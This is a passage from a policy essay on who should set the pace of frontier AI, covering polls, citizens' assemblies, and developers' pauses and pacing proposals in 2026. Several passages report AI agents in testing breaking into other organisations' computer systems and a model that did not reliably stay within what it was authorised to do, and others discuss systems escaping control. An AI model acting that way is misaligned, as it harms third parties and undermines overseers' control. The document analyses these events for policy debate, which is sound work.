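The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Taken literally, it demands too much. Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her answer will change all their lives, yet nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. But the democratic argument needs only a narrower principle, that nobody may expose others to grave harm without answering to them in some way. Nozick's example does not count against this principle, because the suitors had no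 right to marry her, whereas people do have a right not to be killed.

Giving people a say in the pace of AI cannot mean giving each person a veto. If it did, one objector could stop AI, and one patient hoping for a cure could stop a pause. Waiting also exposes people to risk, so those who would die during a delay have as good a claim to be heard as those who fear extinction. The argument is therefore about who decides, and a public that had heard all the evidence might choose to go faster.

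The premise that a few companies set the pace is mostly true, but it leaves out the legislators who let them. Developers work under laws that elected parliaments passed, and a parliament that declines to regulate them has also made a choice. Electing governments that permit AI is a weak way for voters to authorise it, though defenders of the present arrangement can say it counts. Hardly any legislator has ever voted on whether anyone should build superintelligence, and some American senators assumed a pause was impossible before anyone had proposed a vote on one.

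### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on building superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it: a "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and "strong public buy-in". In its announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, FLI complained that companies were pursuing the technology without "broad public consent" and listed dangers well short of extinction, such as economic displacement and the loss of civil liberties.

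According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. The signatories ranged politically from Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, to Meghan Markle.

Each condition guards against a different mistake. Even if scientists agreed that a superintelligence would obey its owners, the public might still reject it because those owners would become too powerful or because nobody would need human workers. Public support, in turn, would not make an unsafe system safe. In this report's terms, the statement's proposal is a pause, though it could become permanent if either condition were never met.

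That danger is real because the statement does not define "broad" or "strong". If 80% of researchers thought superintelligence would be safe, an advocate of speed would call that a consensus, and someone who feared the remaining 20% were right would not. Carlsmith's complaint about people who demand near-total agreement before work resumes applies here. An official body could at least report on scientific opinion. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) describes the United Nations (UN) Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 researchers and the backing of all 193 member states and published its first assessment in July 2026. No comparable body measures what the world's public wants.

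### What Americans tell pollsters

FLI surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and released the poll with the statement. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, if ever. That figure combines the 30% who said nobody should ever develop it with the 34% who would allow it once it was safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Only 5% wanted developers to go as quickly as possible.

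FLI was campaigning for a prohibition, so its results need checking against other polls. The newest is from AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, which surveyed American adults in September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that they were wary of the pace of development, and *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) puts the share who called it too fast at 64%. The match with FLI's figure is a coincidence, because the questions were different and a person can find the pace too fast but still oppose a ban.

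Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 about a temporary ban on any system more powerful than today's, to last until research proved such systems safe. In the poll, 63% chose the ban over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safety standards. Opinion about the ban itself need not have changed, since many people seem to have wanted protection and chosen the mildest option that offered it.

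Of the same voters, 82% agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over it. That is close to a conditional ban on superintelligence, yet it drew almost four times as much support as the ban did when voters had to choose between the ban and standards. Part of the gap comes from the format, because people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they have no alternative to choose. The ban's scope may also have contributed, since it would have covered even systems only slightly better than today's. A year earlier, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* had found 67% in favour of a pause, but its question mentioned that "some experts" had proposed one and gave no argument against it.

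| Pollster and sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight; 1,509 US adults, 30 July–4 August 2025 | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until there are stronger regulations | 67% for, 16% against |
| Future of Life Institute; 2,000 US adults, 29 September–5 October 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% for |
| AI Policy Institute; 1,007 likely US voters, 10–11 June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
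| The same voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| The same voters | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can demonstrate control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| AP-NORC, as reported in the Los Angeles Times; US adults, September 2026 | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Under every wording, very few Americans want faster development or no rules. Support for a halt is less solid. The standards that beat the ban would have to stop AI from helping to make biological weapons or evading human control, and the question assumed that standards can do this, which experts disagree about. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a strict standard would forbid building one, much as a ban would. The poll doesn't show whether a voter who chose standards was in effect choosing a ban without realising it or wanted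 AI to continue with ordinary safeguards.

Smaller differences in wording can also reverse a pattern. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they were more excited or more concerned about AI, concern rose with age, from 41% of those under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more worried than people over 60. Either generation could therefore seem more cautious, depending on which poll is quoted.

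Americans also doubt that they will get the restraint they favour. In the full survey report by the Future of Life Institute (2025), half of respondents expected companies to develop AI that matches human experts with minimal safeguards, and a majority expected superhuman AI to arrive. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who feared losing his job to self-driving lorries, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". If enough voters feel this way, politicians will hear less from them than the polls suggest, which will help bring about the outcome they expect.

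All these polls are limited in a more basic way as evidence for the democratic argument, because their respondents were all Americans, who are about 4% of the people exposed to the risk.

### The proposal for a global citizens' assembly

Polls capture first reactions, often to questions people have never considered. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, accepts that polls give only a broad indication of how the public might judge a policy. A citizens' assembly is meant to do better. Organisers choose members by lottery so that the group resembles the population, pay them, and let them question experts before they make recommendations. According to *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, such assemblies have 40 to 800 members, who often spend 40 hours or more on the subject.

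In September 2026 Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed a global assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both governments and AI companies. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) describes two races, one between companies and one between the United States and China, and treats both as stag hunts. The race between countries helps sustain the race between companies, because American companies cite China when they argue against binding rules.

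Landemore and Tang want a way to verify what developers are doing and a witness that every side finds credible, so that each side has enough trust to hold back. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could do the verifying. But an evaluator that a company hires, and that uses the company's own definition of danger, will not reassure a rival company, let alone a foreign government. An assembly that belongs to neither side might reassure them.

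The obvious way to choose its members is by lottery, which both had recommended with Andrew Sorota in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). If 500 members mirrored the world's population, about 20 would be American, 85 Chinese and 90 Indian. That would be fair to the people at risk, but the US government probably wouldn't welcome it, since American companies build many of the leading models. Members from countries that punish dissent might also be afraid to contradict their governments, which would give a rival government reason to doubt the witness.

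A month earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore had proposed a worldwide process to decide what people want AI to do for them, what nobody should ever allow it to do and who should govern it. Companies whose chatbots reach about a billion people would first use them to consult the public and draft a statement of principles within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would lead to a global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, that could approve, amend or replace the text.

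These questions concern purposes and limits, so somebody would have to translate the answers into rules to set a pace. One such rule might require developers to stop for tests when a model can do a certain kind of dangerous work. An assembly could decide how much risk is tolerable, but it would need evaluators to determine whether a given model exceeds that level.

Landemore acknowledges weaknesses in the first stage. Chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity. She also cites The Economist, which compared 25 AI models with surveys from 88 countries and found that some models were more secular or individualistic than any society on Earth. A summary written by such models could shift everyone's answers in that direction without anyone noticing. Companies would also have a conflict of interest in running a consultation on how far to restrict them, and better models would not remove it.

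Governments would have no legal duty to obey the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which campaigners and governments have cited for decades. She admits that many countries violate it daily. She suggests that countries refusing to take part might lose diplomatic credibility, access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips. The threat over chips could sway a country that imports them, but it would hardly trouble the United States, whose companies design most of the best ones. If AI develops quickly, a norm that takes decades to gain force could come too late.

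In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) offers a less ambitious plan with a stronger incentive. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would spend three months learning about AI and then select three "constitutions", documents that state the values a model should follow. Any developer could ignore them, but the federal government would buy only models trained on one of the three, which would immediately affect companies with government customers. The council would influence how models behave, but developers could still build them as fast as they liked, and the council would represent only one country.

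### Assemblies that have already met

Taiwan has given the clearest demonstration of public deliberation on a question about AI. In March 2024, when fraudsters were using fake videos of celebrities in advertisements, Tang's ministry sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers. Thousands of people replied, and the ministry selected 447 who together matched the population in gender, education, occupation and place of residence, according to Tang. They met online in 44 groups of about ten. An AI system in each group displayed transcripts, limited interruptions and encouraged quiet members to speak. Tang says a group advanced a proposal only if all its members could live with it, which filtered out the most drastic ideas.

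Members supported holding platforms liable for losses from fraudulent advertisements, and Taiwan's legislature later passed a law. This shows that ordinary people can quickly agree on workable rules for a new technology. But agreement was easier here because almost nobody defends fraud. Requiring a proposal everyone can live with could also work badly for superintelligence, since one member may reject any ban and another may reject anything short of one. Most people who received a message ignored it, so the 447 who took part may have been unusually interested in politics or technology, and matching them by age or education would not correct for that.

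Meta has run larger exercises. Landemore reports that in 2022 nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed harassment in the company's virtual reality platform. More than 1,000 people, from both rich and poor countries, took part in each of two forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024. These exercises are some of the best evidence that people of many nationalities can deliberate together about technology. But Meta chose the questions, and did not ask participants whether it should slow down.

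The other companies' experiments had little lasting influence. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI should follow, then trained a model on their answers. That model was less biased in some respects than Anthropic's standard one. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with advice from a few outsiders and from Anthropic's own model. OpenAI paid ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

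Outside AI, organisers have held more than 1,000 assemblies of this kind. DemocracyNext's *New Paper* credits them with reducing polarisation and building trust, but acknowledges that they are slow and expensive. In Canada, assemblies on online expression recommended a regulator for digital services and an ombudsperson, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. Two contributors to that collection warn that many people can take part in an online consultation and still have no real influence if no institution has committed to act.

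Ireland and France show the difference such a commitment makes. An Irish assembly recommended legalising abortion, the government held a referendum in 2018, and voters agreed. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention unfiltered, then rejected some and weakened others. No assembly has yet made a powerful government or company give up something it badly wanted, which is what slowing AI would require.

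The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the emphasis on lotteries and deliberation, and recommends more attention to the lasting publics that shape what people do together. A temporary assembly disbands after it reports, whereas parties, unions and campaign groups can punish a government that ignores them. The two approaches could support each other, because an assembly can show what people think after hearing the evidence and a movement can put political pressure on governments that disregard those views. A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI is already trying to get citizens' deliberation included in the UN's talks on AI.

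### Expertise and past technologies

Voters do not need technical expertise to say how much risk they will accept from superintelligence, just as airline passengers do not need to understand wings to say how safe they want flying to be. Experts are better placed to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but no qualification equips them to decide how much risk other people should accept for a longer life or greater wealth. They also disagree about the chance itself. Bengio's *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) notes that he and Geoffrey Hinton publicly warned of extinction and that Yann LeCun, with whom they shared computing's highest award, rejected the warning. Bengio takes such disagreement as a sign of great uncertainty.

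In practice the two kinds of question are hard to separate. Suppose an assembly will accept a risk of at most 1%. If half the experts put the risk at 0.1% and the rest at 10%, the members have to decide whom to believe. Whoever chooses the witnesses has great power over the result. Frazier's council, for example, would learn about AI from materials compiled by government and industry experts. A fair assembly would need to hear experts who disagree, and to choose some of them itself. But ignorance does not seem to explain public caution. In FLI's poll, people who knew more about AI saw more benefits as well as more dangers, and wanted stricter safeguards.

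Another objection is that nobody asked the public before introducing electricity or the internet, and both turned out well. This is partly wrong, because governments decided where power companies could operate and what they could charge, and Britain's local power stations reflected a political preference. But no country held a vote on whether to have electricity at all, and few people now wish one had. A public nervous about electrocution might have delayed something very useful.

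Electricity could be introduced one town at a time, so towns could learn from their own mistakes and those of others. The democratic argument is strongest where no such trial is possible. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI is a normal technology, ordinary legislation is enough and special authorisation would be excessive. Even if they are wrong, holding an assembly on every new chatbot would make no sense. Authorisation matters most for systems that might escape control or give a few people power that nobody could take back.

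### Other countries and elected leaders

American voters could authorise a slower pace only for companies in the United States. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) lists "jurisdictional arbitrage", where companies move to wherever the rules are weakest, among the obstacles to democratic control. A majority in one country could therefore give up the benefits of faster development and still face the risk. But Americans also have no authority to choose a faster pace that risks extinction on behalf of the Chinese, or of Kenyans, who have no frontier developer to regulate.

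One answer is a treaty between the United States and China. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Whether they are right depends on how much each country fears the other's leadership. Such a treaty would also be only partly democratic, since Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out and the rest of the world would have no part in it. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, see a permanent global assembly as a way to give these people a say. One was already being set up when they wrote, though it was to begin with climate change.

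The hardest case for advocates of restraint is an elected government that chooses speed. In September 2026 President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, even as executives of leading AI companies urged caution. He refused to slow down because China might gain an advantage. Trump won a free election, and presidents are supposed to use their judgement. If public authorisation matters most, his supporters can say that Americans have given it.

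They have a point, and anyone who would respect the public's decision only if it favoured a pause is not making a democratic argument. But the evidence that Americans authorised this choice is weak. Elections combine dozens of issues, and in the AP-NORC poll 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. About half of Republicans thought development was too fast. Roughly eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Respondents did not have to choose between these goals, so the poll does not prove that they would slow AI if China pulled ahead. It does suggest that competing with China, Trump's main reason for speed, matters less to them than the danger he is accepting.

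Congress could obtain a clearer mandate by voting on whether, and under what conditions, a company may build superintelligence. Legislators would then have to defend their votes at the next election. But democracies usually limit what a majority may do, particularly to people who cannot vote, and a later government could not undo an extinction as it could repeal a law. It is also unclear whom the public would trust to carry out the decision. FLI's respondents preferred international scientific organisations, with national governments a close second and companies far behind. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) finds that nearly eight in ten Americans think regulation is urgent but that few agree on who should do it.

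### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a public entitled to decide has to do so at some particular time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He mentioned an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. When smog and traffic became obvious, cities had already spread out around the car.

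For AI, the dilemma affects both the polls and the assemblies. People asked about superintelligence today have to judge something that does not exist, so their answers unsurprisingly depend on the wording. Ten years after its arrival, they would know far more but might be unable to do anything about it. Collingridge thought that late control would be expensive, but it might be impossible with a system that could resist its owners.

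His remedy was to prefer decisions that people can easily reverse if they turn out badly. Applied to AI, this suggests authorising development in stages. Companies could continue with systems whose failures people can repair, but would need new permission before any irreversible step. Landemore's plan to draft principles quickly and let slower assemblies revise them fits this approach.

*What an AI citizens’ assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and that its members could later review whether the officials had acted legitimately. This would partly answer the complaint that deliberation is too slow for AI. But somebody would still have to recognise the irreversible step before a developer took it, and an assembly would be no better at this than the experts who advise it.

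## What happens when developers slow down voluntarily

No parliament or assembly has yet set a pace for AI, so frontier developers decide for themselves when to slow down. In 2026, two of them slowed down several times. These pauses are the best evidence so far of how much restraint companies will show while competing, and of what their competitors do during a pause.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways for a developer to hold back without anyone else's agreement. It can burn a lead, which means getting far enough ahead to slow down and work on safety without falling behind. Or it can drop out of the race, which means slowing down or stopping even though others will overtake it. A developer might drop out because it thinks the next step is too dangerous, because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity even if somebody else will, or because it wants to follow the policy it hopes everyone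 will adopt. After dropping out, it could still do safety research and publish the results for those who stay in the race.

The great advantage of using a lead to slow down for safety work, or of dropping out altogether, is that a cautious company can do either without a powerful body to enforce a joint slowdown. But a developer that uses up its lead gets only as much extra time as the lead is long, and if every company hurries to gain a lead that it can use for safety later, nobody may gain much of one. A developer that drops out leaves the danger from all the others in place.

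### How much time a lead buys

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into an index of AI models' capabilities. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead on that index changed hands 17 times and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, so a typical leader that stopped improving would have lost its place in less than two months. The best open models, which anyone can download, trailed the leaders by about four months. If all the leading companies had stopped together, developers of open models might have caught up in about four months, or somewhat later if they had been relying on the leaders' work.

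These figures may understate the leads, because companies sometimes have better models than they have released. In October Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei has also written that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A leader can probably count on a lead of between seven weeks and a few months.

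Suppose again that the risk of catastrophe is 20%. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, seven weeks of work lowers the risk by about 0.3 percentage points, and four months lowers it by 0.7. If it removes half of the remaining risk each year, the reductions are 1.8 and 4.1 points. On the earlier figures for people now alive, a seven-week delay is worthwhile even if it lowers the risk by slightly less than 0.1 points, so these reductions are worth having, but they leave most of the risk in place.

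Leads may also be getting shorter. In November METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If a rival sped up as much, it would close a seven-week gap in about three and a half weeks.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge, and Transformer ran the news under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In Carlsmith's terms, the company had been willing to drop out of the race if necessary, and was now willing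 only to burn a lead. Leads tend to be short, so a company would seldom meet that condition for long.

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems, and both stopped some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward. The pause lasted two weeks and applied to training that prepared its latest models for release. OpenAI also said in *Path to Astra* that it had kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

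Anthropic described its own measures on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators and, for several weeks, stopped training models on the riskier kinds of simulated task. It released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September.

OpenAI went much further in late September. It said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" (letting the models operate other software) for its most capable models. It set no end date, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Within days, according to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

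No accident prompted Anthropic's next delay. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from an enormous amount of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. The Straits Times adds that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues and paused the general release of new frontier models. Smaller research projects continued, and according to UA.News' *OpenAI and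 Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei concedes that they will make up for part of the delay.

| Developer and month | What stopped | What continued | Length | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning; its largest planned run | The release of GPT-6 Astra, which began on 3 September | Two weeks; largest run on hold until 28 August | Anthropic also paused some training |
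| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests; training on riskier tasks | Other training; the release of Claude Fable 5.1 | Several weeks | OpenAI also paused some training |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Work on less capable models | No end date | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of earlier models | Indefinite | Anthropic released two new models in November |
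| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller research projects; sales of existing models | At least six weeks | OpenAI proposed shared limits |

It is hard to find a clear case of one company pausing because another had. The two August pauses coincided, but each company had just had a scare of its own. OpenAI's September pause may have contributed to Anthropic's later delay, though the reasons Amodei gives are about his own company's safeguards. Meanwhile, rivals kept releasing models. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow similar standards.

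The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. But it also points out that the company mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the share-sale prospectus it filed on 26 October. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so the delay was probably real, even if its exact length is uncertain.

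The pauses are good evidence against the claim that nobody has any choice. Managers decided when training stopped and resumed, and they accepted some disadvantage while others carried on. The pauses barely weaken the claim that advanced AI will exist one day, because both companies still intended to build it. They are also weak evidence that one company can change the date it arrives. If a rival takes the lead during a six-week pause, the world's most advanced model is delayed by less than six weeks.

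Some of the year's delays were involuntary. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI postponed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its abilities to be similar, according to Fortune (2026). A government can evidently delay a finished product.

### Calls to pace the frontier

On 28 July employees of frontier developers published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the programmer Simon Willison, it had 1,324 signatures by early August, including those of Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

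The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the letter contains no call for a stop or a pause, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads it as a request to prepare for coordination later, which is much the same idea as Carlsmith's "building the brakes". This explains how so many people could sign while continuing to build the technology. The letter is strong evidence that the signatories were worried, but weaker evidence that they would accept a particular limit on their own work.

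The day after the letter appeared, Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios concluded that no developer could risk slowing down alone. Within three weeks, OpenAI announced that it had slowed part of its training on its own, though only briefly.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the letter he had signed, arguing in September that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His reasons were the summer's accidents and the growing use of AI to build better AI. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Looking for the dangers of agents in that period's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting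 on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn plenty from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of its own employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
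3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which costs it some privacy but does not slow it down.

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would help against criminals who misuse AI, but it would do much less about a system that escapes from its developer or one that the developer uses to build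 its successor.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own delay of Muse over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported. That delay shows that a company can hold back a product without a general agreement, but a general slowdown is meant for cases in which some companies would not do so on their own.

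Amodei's third step is to coordinate with China while continuing to deny it advanced chips. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which attacked the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American dominance. A government that believes this will not see an American slowdown as a reason to slow down too.

### What became of the three steps

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It is still the widest commitment of its kind, because it includes Meta and xAI, whose leaders had promised less than Altman and Amodei. But it deals with how companies supervise themselves, so a company could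 keep every promise in it and still train models as fast as its chips allowed.

Anthropic has carried out most of the first step. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company laptops and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of its models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require narrowly defined deletions, which METR may dispute in public. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the negotiations over these terms were difficult because both Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Companies still choose their own evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi concludes that the commitment has "not entirely survived contact with reality", because even well-meaning companies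 have trade secrets to protect.

That seems a little harsh for an arrangement only weeks old. METR's staff could probably confirm whether Anthropic had started pretraining, and a published confirmation would answer much of Tech Trenches' criticism.

The second step has progressed less, though the two leading companies each published a proposal on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants a law to set the pace. One of its rules would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic will meanwhile try a 14-day wait, during which it may use the new model for safety and security research but not to make future models more capable.

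Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this offer so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour who proposes to slow to 50, when he ought to stop. He now thinks 85 would be more accurate than 50. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his own view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from the level of capability he fears. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, whereas six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei says he wants.

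Even these totals are too high if the company's older models keep improving its next one during each wait. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a small first step, and they give people some time to examine a new model before it influences its successor. But they are far less time than he says is needed.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would raise these limits as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. They also write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, and Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Both companies are in effect promising to stop competing in some circumstances, which they would not do if they thought restraint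 was pointless. But neither has said what evidence would make it stop, and Anthropic has already withdrawn one promise to pause.

### Losing ground to less careful developers

A careful developer that pauses may lose its lead to a careless one. In an earlier example, a newcomer with a 10% risk of catastrophe and a one in four chance of finishing first brought the overall risk down from 20% to 17.5%. If a long pause cut its chance of finishing first to one in eight, the overall risk would rise to almost 19%. Even if the pause made the newcomer's system perfectly safe, the overall risk would only fall back to 17.5%.

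A pause can reduce overall risk if it leads rivals to take more care. Suppose the newcomer's pause doesn't make its own system any safer but lowers its rivals' risk from 20% to 18%. The overall risk is then 17%, lower than if the newcomer had never paused. A small improvement among many competitors can reduce overall risk more than a large one at a single company.

Amodei's defence of Anthropic relies on this kind of influence, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in them. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this account. But Amodei acknowledges that the leading company has the most influence and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore draws its competitors into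 two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. So far, rivals have copied practices that take little time more readily than they have copied delays.

The events of 2026 also suggest that a company can delay a release without being ruined. Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months, and by September the political scientist Dave Karpf thought the company was winning the AI race. This is only one case, and a company that withholds a model from customers can still use it in its own research. A long halt in training would be a harder test, and no leading developer has tried one.

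### Whether pacing serves the companies that propose it

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and he believes nothing about AI's future is inevitable. But he does not think the leading company, which was then about to go public, should set the pace for everyone. If all developers slowed down equally, the leader would stay ahead. Amodei himself presents it as an advantage that developers could coordinate their pace without sacrificing their commercial position or America's lead.

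The timing gives critics more reason for suspicion. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. Amodei announced the delay 11 days later, and the shares rose by about 7% that morning. Tech Trenches infers that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost. But it acknowledges that funds tracking a major share index had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise the announcement caused. The blog notes that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule, including two new models ten days before the shares began trading.

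A company's self-interest is a good reason to look for evidence that it has given something up. OpenAI cancelled a release, and Anthropic apparently lost much of its lead with Mythos, so both have done this at least once. Anthropic's 14-day wait is less persuasive, because it is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. Mynavi News reports that his proposed law would apply to companies at or near the frontier, so it should not burden small start-ups. It could still protect the leaders from a company just behind them, for instance if the leaders helped to write the standards. Karpf's objection is therefore a strong argument against letting companies set the pace, but not against slowing down.

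### Competition law

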